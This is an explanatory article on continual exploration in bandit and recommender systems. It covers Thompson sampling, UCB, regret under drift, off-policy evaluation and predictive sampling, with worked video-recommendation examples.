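# Continual exploration in recommendation, advertising and other changing settings

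## What exploration is and why it normally fades

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action partly to find out how well it works, even though the result may be worse now. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current knowledge. A system that learns from the results of its own choices has to do some of both. The mathematical study of this trade-off goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must pick a treatment for each new patient while still learning which treatment works. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject from Thompson's paper to its modern uses in advertising, website design and network routing.

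A learning system can explore less and less if its environment stays the same, because what it has learned stays true. In recommendation and advertising, the environment rarely stays the same, because both the audience's tastes and the catalogue change.

### A home page choosing a video

On a video service whose home page shows each visitor one video, showing a particular video is an action. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as 1 if the visitor plays the video and 0 if not. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, often by assigning each one a probability. For example, it might show a cooking video to 90 percent of visitors and a concert to the rest. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a reward like this as a convenient proxy for a longer-term aim such as revenue or customer satisfaction.

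A recommendation system gets no data on whether a visitor would have played a video it didn't show. A repeated choice with this limitation is called a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. Choosing stocks doesn't have this limitation, since an investor who buys one stock can look up afterward how the others did.

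Usually the service has some information about the visitor before it chooses a video, such as location, device or time of day. The problem is then a contextual bandit, and the service has to learn a good policy for matching videos to visitors, since one video may suit some people and bore others. In full reinforcement learning, the choice also affects later situations. A visitor who sees the first episode of a series today may return for the second tomorrow, so the system has to value a whole sequence of choices.

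### Three ways to explore

A greedy system never explores. It estimates each video's play rate from past data and shows the video with the highest estimate. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the standard reason why this fails: the best option can do badly on its first trial, look worse than it is, and never get another. The system can also get stuck on a worse option that does well early. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Russo, Van Roy and colleagues simulated a greedy system with three options whose true success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst option succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises above 0.5, the starting value that the untried options still have. The system keeps choosing it, its estimate settles near 0.7, and the system never tries the other two.

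The same tutorial uses example counts to show how the main remedies differ. Suppose the cooking video has had 1,000 showings and 600 plays, the concert 1,000 showings and 400 plays, and a new documentary 5 showings and 2 plays. The cooking video is almost certainly better than the concert, but the documentary has had too few showings to say much about it.

Epsilon-greedy chooses an option at random with a small probability epsilon and otherwise chooses the one that looks best. With $k$ options, the one that looks best is chosen with probability $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/k$ and each of the others with probability $\epsilon/k$. If epsilon is 0.1, the cooking video appears on 93.3 percent of visits and the concert and the documentary on 3.3 percent each. The method is easy to build and its probabilities are easy to record. But it wastes trials, because the concert, which has almost no chance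 of being best, gets as many as the documentary.

Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and choose the option with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$, where $t$ is the number of visits so far and $n$ is the number of times the video has been shown. After 2,005 visits the cooking video scores 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and the concert 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. The documentary scores 0.4 + 1.74 = 2.14, so the method shows it next. Its bonus shrinks with each showing. If its play rate stayed at 0.4, the documentary would lose its lead after roughly 146 showings in total.

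Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each video's true play rate, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the video with the highest draw. If every play rate was equally likely at the start, the cooking video now has a narrow distribution around 0.6, while the documentary has a broad one that extends well past 0.6. On one visit the draws might be 0.61 for the cooking video, 0.39 for the concert and 0.68 for the documentary, so the documentary would be shown. Russo and colleagues put the chance of being selected at about 0.82 for the cooking video, 0 for the concert and 0.18 for the documentary. Each video's chance of selection equals the probability, given the data, that it is the best of the three. One more showing without a play would cut the documentary's chance to about 0.10, and one more play would raise it to about 0.29.

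### Regret, and why exploration can shrink in a fixed world

Regret is reward lost relative to a benchmark. In a fixed world the benchmark is the option with the highest average reward, $\mu^*$, and the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the action chosen in round $t$. If the true play rates are 0.6 for the cooking video and 0.4 for the other two, each showing of the concert or the documentary costs 0.2 plays on average. Epsilon-greedy with epsilon fixed at 0.1 loses about 13 plays per 1,000 visits, and goes on losing them for as long as it runs, long after the ranking has become obvious. Regret of this kind is linear, because it grows in proportion to time.

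Reducing epsilon over time solves this problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a schedule in which epsilon equals $K/(d^2 t)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $d$ is a number smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. With three videos and $d$ set to 0.1, the schedule gives 10 percent exploration at visit 3,000 and 0.1 percent at visit 300,000. Total regret then grows only with the logarithm of time. However, someone has to guess $d$ in advance, and performance drops quickly if the guess is poor. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses fixed values of epsilon in its experiments because an earlier empirical comparison had found no practical advantage in decreasing ones.

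Exploration cannot stop altogether, even in a fixed world. Under a lower bound that goes back to Lai and Robbins, any strategy that does well on every problem of this type must show the concert at least about $\ln n / 0.081$ times when the number of visits $n$ is large. Here 0.081 measures how easy it is to tell a play rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6. That comes to about 114 showings in the first 10,000 visits and 170 in the first million. The count keeps growing, but its share of all visits falls from 1.1 percent to less than 0.02 percent.

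All of this depends on old observations staying valid. A thousand showings of the concert establish its play rate permanently only if that rate does not change. Russo and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling's exploratory choices fade to zero in a fixed system, but that the learner should never stop exploring in a drifting one. They add that no algorithm can guarantee that regret vanishes over time in a drifting system, and that how much remains depends on how fast the system changes.

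### Four reasons to keep exploring

Users' tastes change over time. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, separate a user's longer-lasting preferences from shorter-term intents, and treat both as hidden states that change. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) compares each day's interactions on an industrial platform with those of a fixed reference day, and reports continual drift that makes a model outdated if it is not updated. But a count of which items people interacted with also changes when the catalogue changes or the platform shows different items, so it does not isolate changes in taste.

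Because items come and go, a recommender would need to keep exploring even if viewers' tastes never changed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mention the changing pool of available ads as one way real ad placement differs from the basic bandit problem. Upper confidence bound methods typically begin by trying every option once, so in a catalogue that gains a thousand videos a day, they would keep having new videos to try.

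A recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows. That alone is a reason to explore early on, as the greedy failures above illustrate. When conditions also change, the system has reason to keep exploring indefinitely. For example, if the concert's play rate climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 after the band wins a prize, a system that no longer shows the concert gets no feedback that could reveal the rise.

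Companies train each new model on recent logs, and logs full of current favorites are poor data for learning about anything else. Slivkins's rule of thumb for having enough data is that the number of informative events, such as clicks, that arrive while conditions stay roughly the same should far exceed the number of actions multiplied by the number of features describing the situation. A simple news site with 100 visitors a second, a click rate of at least 2 percent and conditions that stay roughly the same for a week collects more than 1.2 million clicks in that time. If it chooses among 4 topics using 3 features, the product is only 12. For a page that picks among 100,000 videos using 50 features, the product would be 5 million, and the same traffic would fall short.

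All four reasons imply that exploration is a sacrifice worth making. In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) partly disagree. They argue that recommender systems inherently need exploration and that it can improve users' experience fairly soon, as well as improving the model later.

### Gradual drift, sudden change and drift the system causes

How a system should respond depends on the kind of change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the two usual assumptions, gradual drift and piecewise change. Under gradual drift, the rate of change has a constant upper limit. If a play rate can shift by less than 0.001 a day, a video at 0.6 needs more than 100 days to fall to 0.5, and last week's data are still nearly right. Under piecewise change, conditions stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. In *Learning Contextual Bandits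 in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018), Wu, Iyer and Wang give the example of a sports season that ends with a championship, after which seasonal fans may move to another sport. The recommender isn't told when this happens. They prove that an algorithm that fails to model such changes must suffer linear regret. Their own algorithm tracks its prediction errors, discards a model whose errors too often exceed their expected range, and starts a new one.

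Prediction errors can also set the amount of exploration directly. *PEARL* (2026) multiplies the uncertainty bonus by a running average of its recent errors for each user. When a user's tastes shift, the errors jump and exploration rises; for a predictable user the bonus falls toward zero. However, this method can miss new interests because errors come only from displayed items. If a viewer who still likes cooking videos takes up chess but is shown only cooking videos, those videos will produce no errors and the bonus won't rise.

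In both the gradual and the sudden case the change may be exogenous, meaning that the system's own actions do not cause it. Hong and colleagues assume this in their model, where the user's next state does not depend on what the recommender just did. They can therefore measure regret against the best option at each moment, which is the natural benchmark under drift. Regret is harder to interpret when the recommendations change what people want. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show this difficulty for an opponent who reacts to the player's moves. Regret compares what the player earned with what a different sequence of choices would have earned, but different choices would also have changed the rewards. For example, a month of concert recommendations might have made users love concerts, but a log from a month of cooking videos cannot show whether that would have happened.

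### Learning every day without exploring

Continual learning is different from continual exploration, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines its subject as the problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Formally, it treats every agent as switching among a set of simpler policies as it gains experience. An agent that settles on one policy for good has stopped learning, as a Go player might after mastering the game, while a continual learner keeps switching. The definition does not require the agent to take any action to gain information.

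A video service can retrain its model on the day's plays every night and still never explore, because each morning it shows whatever the new model ranks highest. The greedy system in the simulation by Russo and colleagues updated its estimates after every action and still got stuck on the worst option. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews the research on recommenders that keep learning and finds that it has mainly studied how to update models from streams of data. A system can also explore without learning, for example when a page puts random videos in one slot but nobody retrains the model.

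However, Slivkins cites results showing that greedy contextual systems can do nearly as well as the best exploring ones when visitors are varied enough, because serving varied visitors already produces varied data. Those results assume a fixed relation between visitors, videos and rewards, though, and even varied visitors produce no data about a video that the model ranks last for everyone.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

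Before putting a new policy in front of users, a company would like to know how well it would do. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data that another policy collected, and the basic tool is importance sampling, also known as inverse propensity scoring. Go through the log, keep the records in which the new policy would have made the same choice, divide each reward by the probability with which the old policy made that choice, and average over all the records, counting the discarded ones as zero. (If the new policy is itself random, multiply each reward by the new policy's probability as well.)

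Suppose 1,000 people visit, half of them sports fans, and we want to estimate how many would play match highlights if everyone were shown them. The old policy shows the highlights to fans with probability 0.8 and to everyone else with probability 0.1. Of the 400 fans who see them, 200 play them; of the 50 other visitors who see them, 5 do. The raw play rate is 205 out of 450, or 46 percent, which is far too high because most of the people who saw the highlights were fans. Importance sampling counts each fan's play as 1/0.8 = 1.25 plays and each other visitor's play as 1/0.1 = 10. The total is 250 + 50 = 300 plays per 1,000 visits, or 30 percent. Applying the observed play rates of 50 and 10 percent to the two halves of the audience gives the same result.

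Now suppose the old policy never showed highlights to the other visitors. Their half of the audience then contributes nothing to the estimate, which drops to 25 percent. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) identifies the size of this error as the expected reward on the actions that the old policy could not take, here the missing 5 points. The estimate would still be 25 percent if those visitors played highlights nine times out of ten, although the right answer would then be 70 percent. More data of the same kind would not help. For every kind of visitor, the old policy therefore needs to have a non-zero probability of taking each action that the new policy might take. This condition fails when a policy always shows its top choice or when an item is new, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods then cannot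 evaluate the untried actions.

A probability just above zero is not much better. If the old policy had shown highlights to the other visitors one time in a thousand, a single play among them would count as 1,000 plays and could greatly change the estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a threshold above which giving an action some probability, rather than none, is certain to reduce the average squared error. For 500 such visitors and a play rate of 10 percent, the threshold is about 2 percent.

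The probabilities also have to be logged correctly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) describes a large online store whose recommender samples items in proportion to their scores, so the probabilities can be recovered afterward. Slivkins warns that logging often goes wrong in practice, for example when a business rule overrides the system's choice and the log records the replacement. Under drift, even a perfect estimate only measures how the new policy would have done when the old one was collecting the data, and next month's visitors may be different.

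### What a safety guarantee can promise

A safety guarantee is a proved or statistically tested limit on how badly a policy may perform, under stated assumptions. The limit is often relative to a baseline policy, the existing system whose performance is already accepted. The four forms of guarantee differ considerably in what they ensure.

The most familiar evaluation is a test of a frozen policy. Engineers fix a candidate, evaluate it on held-out data or in a live trial, and release it if it beats the baseline by a clear enough margin. The result applies to that candidate during the test period, and once the service retrains, that policy is no longer running.

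A limit on cumulative loss, such as the logarithmic regret bounds, caps the total number of plays lost during learning, including those lost to exploration. It doesn't restrict when the losses occur or whom they affect, so a bound of 100 lost plays allows all 100 to fall in one afternoon. Most such bounds also apply to averages over many possible runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a standard upper confidence bound method has a small chance of regret proportional to the length of the run, and that this chance shrinks fairly slowly as the run gets longer.

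A limit at every step is stricter. Russo and colleagues describe a simple version that allows only actions whose expected reward exceeds a floor. With a floor of 0.5, the cooking video qualifies, but the documentary does not, because it had 2 plays in 5 showings. The documentary may well be the best of the three, but the system can learn this only if similar videos do well enough to raise the documentary's estimated reward above the floor. The floor also depends on the system's current estimates, so it protects less reliably when they are out of date.

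The last form limits the probability of failure per update. Each new version goes live only after a test that would wrongly pass a worse-than-baseline policy at most, for example, 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a service that updates daily could release as many as 18 bad versions in a year. A simple way to hold the chance of even one bad release to 5 percent over the whole year is to divide the 5 percent by 365, which allows each test an error rate of about 0.014 percent. With the usual error bounds for importance sampling, a test that strict needs about three times as much data for the same precision. A service that updates indefinitely has to keep lowering the error rate allowed per test to keep the total under any fixed limit, and collecting enough data for each stricter test takes longer while the audience keeps changing.

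## How the speed of change sets the amount of exploration

A system has to keep exploring when conditions keep changing, but the right amount depends on how fast they change. Faster change favors more exploration because old knowledge becomes outdated sooner, but it also makes exploring less worthwhile because new knowledge stays useful for less time.

### Two options that swap places

Suppose a service has two videos whose play rates differ by $D$, and the videos swap places every $L$ visits. The system usually shows the video that appears better and tries the other with probability $e$. To detect that the other video has become better, the system needs $c/D^2$ trials of that video, where $c$ is a constant that depends on how much certainty the designers require. Halving $D$ therefore quadruples the number of trials needed.

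The system loses plays in two ways. Trials of the worse video cost $D$ each on average, which comes to $eD$ per visit. And after each swap the system needs $c/(D^2 e)$ visits to collect enough trials, and loses about $D$ on each of them. That is $c/(De)$ per swap, or $c/(eDL)$ when spread over the $L$ visits between swaps. So

$$\text{loss per visit} \approx eD + \frac{c}{eDL}.$$

Raising $e$ increases the cost of trials and reduces the cost of delay. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

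$$e = \frac{\sqrt{c/L}}{D}, \qquad \text{with a loss of } 2\sqrt{c/L} \text{ per visit.}$$

With $c = 8$, $D = 0.1$ and $L = 100{,}000$, the best exploration rate is about 0.09 and the loss is about 0.018 plays per visit. A system that never explores sticks with one video, so it shows the wrong video half the time and loses 0.05 plays per visit. The table keeps $c$ and $D$ the same and varies the speed of change.

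| Visits between swaps | Best exploration rate | Visits needed to notice a swap | Plays lost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.8% | 28,300 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 8.9% | 8,900 | 0.018 |
| 12,800 | 25% | 3,200 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 0.080 |

By this formula, when $L$ is below 12,800, even the best exploration rate loses more than never exploring. But the formula overstates the loss when swaps are frequent, because it treats every trial as a loss, while trials made between a swap and its discovery show the better video. Allowing for this lowers the loss by $2c/(DL)$, which is only 0.0016 at 100,000 visits between swaps but 0.0125 at 12,800. The break-even point then falls to 3,200 visits, below which exploring does not help. At 3,200 visits, the best exploration rate is one half, which is the same as choosing a video at random.

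The minimum loss does not depend on $D$. A larger gap increases the loss from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to detect, and the two effects cancel.

The example ignores the favorite's play rate, which also falls in a true swap. A system that tracks this rate could notice the fall without exploring. Exploration matters most when only the neglected option changes, as with the concert that became popular after the band won a prize.

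### A budget for change

Real drift does not follow a regular schedule. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, replace the schedule with a variation budget $V$. In each round, take the largest change in any option's average reward, and add these changes up over all $T$ rounds. The total must not exceed the budget:

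$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_{t+1}(k) - \mu_t(k) \right| \le V.$$

The budget limits the total change but not its timing. Ten swaps that each change play rates by 0.1 over a million visits use a budget of 1, and so does a single video whose play rate falls slowly from 1 to 0.

For $K$ options, Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a regret smaller than a constant times $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, measured against the best option in each round. The proof constructs a problem that is as hard as the variation budget $V$ allows. It divides the $T$ rounds into batches of length $B$. In each batch, one option drawn at random has a mean reward of $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and all the others have a mean reward of $1/2$. The draws are independent, so nothing learned in one batch helps in the next.

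If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{B}$, a batch is too short for any policy to identify the good option reliably. The policy then loses about $\varepsilon B = \sqrt{B}$ per batch, or $T/\sqrt{B}$ over the whole run. Shorter batches increase the total loss but use more of the budget, since there are $T/B$ changes of size $\varepsilon$. The shortest batches the budget allows have a length of about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which makes the total loss about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

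With a million visits, a drift budget of 1 and a small number of options, the hardest case has, ignoring constant factors, 100 batches of 10,000 visits. In each batch, the good option is better by 0.01. The policy loses a reward of about 100 per batch and 10,000 in total, equal to 1 percent of the number of visits. Raising the budget to 8 gives 400 batches of 2,500 visits and a gap of 0.02, which doubles the total loss to 20,000.

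The swap model gives the same powers of $V$ and $T$. For a given drift per visit, $v = D/L$, large gaps are easy to detect and ignoring small ones loses little. The loss is greatest at an intermediate gap, where exploring and not exploring lose the same amount. By the simple formula, that loss is $\frac{1}{2}(16cv)^{1/3}$ per visit. With the drift in the main example, the worst case is a gap of 0.05 with a swap every 50,000 visits, and the loss is 0.025 per visit.

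If drift is steady, the budget $V$ grows in proportion to time. Setting $V = vT$ makes the lower bound a constant times $(Kv)^{1/3}T$, which is linear in $T$, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. This makes precise Russo and colleagues' point that no algorithm can make regret vanish in a drifting system. If $V$ instead grows as $T^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ below 1, the best achievable regret grows as $T^{(2+\beta)/3}$, so the average loss per round can still shrink toward zero.

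Besbes and colleagues also simulated two options whose success rates rose and fell in opposite waves. With a fixed budget of 3 and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, their algorithm's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When they let the budget grow as $T^{0.5}$, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.92}$, faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$. The runs may have been too short for the long-run rate to appear.

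### A few abrupt changes

Regret can be lower when conditions change only a few times, even if the changes are large. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies conditions that stay fixed between jumps at unknown times. With $S$ jumps in $T$ rounds, a well-tuned policy can keep its regret to about $\sqrt{ST}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The total loss in the swap model, with $S = T/L$ swaps, is $2\sqrt{cST}$, which also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$.

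With one or a few jumps, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ under a fixed variation budget. The difference arises because a budget can be divided among many small changes, each of which ends before it could be detected, as in the hard case in the proof by Besbes and colleagues. But abrupt change loses this advantage if jumps keep occurring in a fraction $r$ of rounds. Garivier and Moulines's bound is then proportional to $\sqrt{r \ln(1/r)}$ per round, and total regret is again linear in $T$.

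They also prove that exploring too little can lead to large regret when the best option changes. Let $R$ be a policy's regret over $T$ visits when nothing changes. If the run is divided into equal stretches and a neglected option becomes the best one during a single stretch chosen at random, the policy's expected regret is at least a constant times $T/R$. A policy that loses about 100 plays in a million visits when nothing changes must therefore lose on the order of 10,000 when this change occurs. To do tolerably well in both cases, a policy has to accept a loss of about 1,000 plays in each.

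The main strength of the classic methods, that they explore less and less over time, becomes a weakness when the world changes. In the earlier example of a fixed world, the minimum number of showings for the concert video was 114 in the first 10,000 visits and only about 56 in the next 990,000, or one every 17,700 visits. If the concert video then became the better one, collecting ten new observations at that rate would take about 177,000 visits.

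*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) deals with a seller who must find a good price while demand shifts, and gives a single lower bound that covers both kinds of change. When customers' features play no role, the bound reduces to $\sqrt{sT}$ for demand with $s$ stable periods and to $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for demand with a variation budget $V$. So the same two rates apply beyond choosing among a fixed list of options.

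### Ways to forget

A policy that tracks change has to discard old data at some point. A sliding window keeps only the most recent observations, say the last 10,000 visits. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of older observations. If each observation loses 0.01 percent of its weight per visit, it still has 37 percent after 10,000 visits. With restarts, the system discards all its data at fixed intervals and begins again. With change detection, it does so only when the data suggest a change, as in the algorithm by Wu and colleagues that discards a model after too many surprising errors.

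Forgetting old data is enough to make a system keep exploring. An upper confidence bound method normally counts every past showing of an option, so a poor option's bonus stays small for a long time. If the method counts only the last 10,000 visits, old showings drop out of the count, the bonus grows back, and the system tries the option again. With play rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the weaker video settles permanently at about 310 showings in every 10,000 visits, or about 3 percent. In a fixed world, its share falls below 0.02 percent.

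In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, three options had success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third option's rate was 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. A standard upper confidence bound method, which doesn't forget old results, found the improved option quickly because it had played that option so rarely that the option's exploration bonus was still large. After the rate fell back to 0.4, the method took very long to return to the first option. This is probably because, after 2,000 rounds at 0.9, the third option's average would need another 8,000 rounds at 0.4 to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. Versions of the method that forget old results, through a window or a discount, wasted much less time.

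How long the memory should be depends on the drift. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, analyze a sliding window for linear bandits, in which an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights drift. For a single feature and a window of $w$ rounds, their bound on regret is of the order of

$$wV + \frac{T}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where $V$ is now the total change in the weights. A long window makes the first term large, because it contains stale data. A short window makes the second term large, because it leaves few observations to average over. In a run of a million rounds with a budget of 1, a window of 1,000 gives about 32,600 and a window of 100,000 gives about 103,200. The best choice is $(T/V)^{2/3}$, or 10,000 rounds, which gives 20,000. It is no accident that this matches the batch length in the lower bound: by the time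 the hardest world changes, the learner has only just gathered enough data to be useful.

The same rule sets how often to restart a learning algorithm. Besbes and colleagues restart Exp3 after every batch of rounds. Exp3 gives more weight to options that have given high rewards and makes a small share of its choices at random. With two options, a million rounds and a variation budget of 1, the recommended batch is about 11,000 rounds long. The resulting regret matches their lower bound except for a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of options. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) applies the same method to pricing, restarting a learning algorithm after batches of equal length.

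In advertising, the available options also change from one moment to the next. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, note that the sliding window's best rate depends on a geometric condition on the features of the available actions. For general action sets that change every round, earlier upper-confidence methods had a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}V^{1/4}$. Hu and colleagues reach $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ if the budget $V$ is known. For a million rounds and a budget of 1, these bounds are about 31,600 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

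The method restarts at fixed intervals and treats drift within each block as an error in the model. If the system assumes that users' preferences have not changed since the start of a block, its predictions are wrong by at most the drift since then multiplied by the size of the features. In each block, the system can therefore run an existing algorithm that tolerates small model errors of unknown size. The proof allows the set of ads to depend on the system's earlier actions, for example when a user has reached the maximum number of showings for one campaign, but it requires the drift in preferences to be exogenous, meaning that those actions do not affect it.

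### When nobody knows the rate of change

Choosing any of these settings requires knowing the budget or the number of jumps in advance, which a real service rarely does. A fixed guess can work for slow drift. Cheung and colleagues show that a window of $T^{2/3}$ rounds, chosen without knowing the budget $V$, gives regret of order $(V+1)T^{2/3}$. But this bound becomes useless once the budget reaches $T^{1/3}$, which is only 100 in a run of a million rounds.

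Their remedy is to learn the window length as well. The algorithm divides time into blocks and treats the candidate windows as the options of a second bandit problem. At the start of each block, an Exp3-style learner picks a window, and the ordinary algorithm runs with it. The learner then uses the block's total reward as feedback on that window. The system therefore explores window lengths as well as videos. For a budget of at least 1, the regret rises to the order of $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, so in the running example, not knowing the drift multiplies the regret by about three.

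Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*, avoid that penalty. Their algorithm needs neither the number of jumps $S$ nor the total variation $V$, and its regret is of the order of the smaller of $\sqrt{KST}$ and $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The main novelty is a set of replay phases, in which the algorithm temporarily returns to an earlier way of choosing. Because its earlier choices were more exploratory, a replay collects new data on options it has since dropped, and a mismatch with the old results reveals a change. The algorithm schedules replays often enough to catch large changes early, but rarely enough to limit the regret they add.

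A designer may also be unsure whether there is any drift at all. An older algorithm, EXP3.S, has a parameter that trades off performance with and without drift. Its regret is about $\sqrt{T}$ against the best single option when the parameter is 1, and about $\sqrt{ST}$ against the best option at each moment when the parameter is the number of changes, $S$. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) obtains both bounds at once, but only where losses contain no random noise and do not react to the learner. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also needs no advance tuning, in a setting where both the losses and the constraints on the system's choices drift.

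These results settle much of the theory of worst-case rates, but these rates describe the hardest environment the budget allows and don't show which options are worth exploring in a particular environment.

### Two coins and the durability of information

The methods above estimate present conditions better by forgetting old data. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) argue that a system also needs to consider how long new information will remain useful, which they call the durability of information.

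Their central example is a game with two coins. In each round the player tosses one of them and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After every round there is a 99 percent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces the second one. The player knows these rules but can't see whether the coin has been replaced.

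One toss of the second coin reveals what kind of coin it is, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next round, so the best policy is to toss the first coin every time and earn 99 cents a round.

Thompson sampling does much worse, earning at most 75 cents a round. Its draw for the first coin is always 0.99, but its draw for the second is 1 about half the time, and the player tosses the coin with the higher draw. So the player tosses the second coin in at least 49.5 percent of rounds and wins about 50 cents on average in those rounds.

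The gap can be far larger. Suppose there are many coins like the second one, but only 1 percent of the coins in the bag always land heads. With enough coins, at least one of Thompson sampling's draws will nearly always equal 1, so it will nearly always toss a coin that lands tails. It earns at most 2 cents a round, while the best policy still earns 99.

Adding a window, a discount or a change detector does not solve this. Liu and colleagues check several variants of Thompson sampling with such features, and all of them still toss the second coin some of the time. Better estimates of the coin's present state do not help, because that state hardly matters for the future. In the swap model's terms, the second coin changes too fast for exploration to be worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to an ad with a limited lifetime, since anything the system learns about the ad loses its value when the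 campaign ends.

### Predictive sampling

The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, predictive sampling, changes what the system draws at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible present. Predictive sampling draws a plausible future, and in each round it works as follows:

1. From its current beliefs, it draws a sequence of future rewards for every option, starting with the next round.
2. It calculates what each option's expected reward would be now if those future rewards were the true ones.
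3. It chooses the option with the highest result, observes the reward and updates its beliefs.

In symbols, with $H_{t-1}$ for the history so far and $\hat{R}_{t+1:\infty}$ for the imagined future, the estimate in the second step is

$$\hat{\theta}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid H_{t-1},\; R_{t+1:\infty} \leftarrow \hat{R}_{t+1:\infty}\right].$$

The speed of change affects the second step. If an option changes slowly, its future rewards carry a lot of information about its present value, so the estimate varies widely between imagined futures and is sometimes high enough for the system to try the option. If the option changes quickly, its future rewards carry almost no information about its present value, and the estimate stays near the average.

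In the two-coin game, suppose the imagined future begins with heads for the second coin. That is weak evidence about the coin on the table, because a different coin will probably produce the next toss. The estimate for the second coin therefore stays between 0.49 and 0.51. Since this never exceeds 0.99, predictive sampling always tosses the first coin.

Now suppose that a new coin arrives only once in a thousand rounds on average. If the next toss is heads, the present coin lands heads with a probability of 0.9995, which is more than 0.99. Until the system has tossed the second coin, it therefore chooses that coin about half the time. This makes sense because a coin that always lands heads would bring an extra cent per round for about 2,000 rounds, while a trial costs only about 50 cents on average. In a world that never changes, an endless sequence of future rewards reveals everything about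 an option, so predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

For some kinds of drift, the system can avoid drawing an endless series of future rewards. For example, an option's average reward may wander around a long-run level, with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 setting how much of the current deviation carries over to the next round. The system can then draw its estimate from a bell curve with the same center as in Thompson sampling but a narrower spread. If the random noise in each reward and the long-run variation in the average both have a variance of 1, the variance of the draw for an option not tried lately is 56 percent of the Thompson sampling value when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 0.5 percent when it is 0.1. The system therefore explores an option almost as much as Thompson sampling does when deviations last, but hardly at all when they fade quickly.

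Liu and colleagues also give an approximate version for yes-or-no rewards that depend on features. For larger problems, they suggest training a neural network to generate the imagined rewards directly. Designers would then not have to specify how rewards drift, but the quality of exploration would depend on how well the network estimated its own uncertainty.

In simulations, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling at every combination of durabilities tested. It also outperformed a sliding window, a discounted method and periodic restarts. However, it was given the parameters of the drift in advance, which is a considerable advantage over a real service. The mathematical guarantee is also loose for moderate drift. In a version of the game where the first coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the bound proves that predictive sampling is better than Thompson sampling only for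 replacement chances above 85 percent per round.

The guarantee shows that more change need not mean more regret. For options whose values are redrawn at random, the bound for predictive sampling falls toward zero as redraws approach one per round, while the bound for the restart method of Besbes and colleagues keeps rising. Part of the difference comes from the benchmark. Besbes and colleagues compare the learner with someone who always knows which option is currently best, whereas Liu and colleagues compare it with someone who has to infer this from the rewards of other rounds. When values are redrawn every round, those rewards carry no information about which option is currently best.

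### Do varied users make exploration unnecessary?

The results that Slivkins cites on greedy systems raise a different objection, that varied visitors may supply enough data without deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that they can in a model with two options, where the reward of each is a weighted sum of the visitor's features plus noise. The greedy system estimates these weights from past data. Under certain conditions, its regret grows only with the logarithm of time, which is as slow as any algorithm can achieve in this problem.

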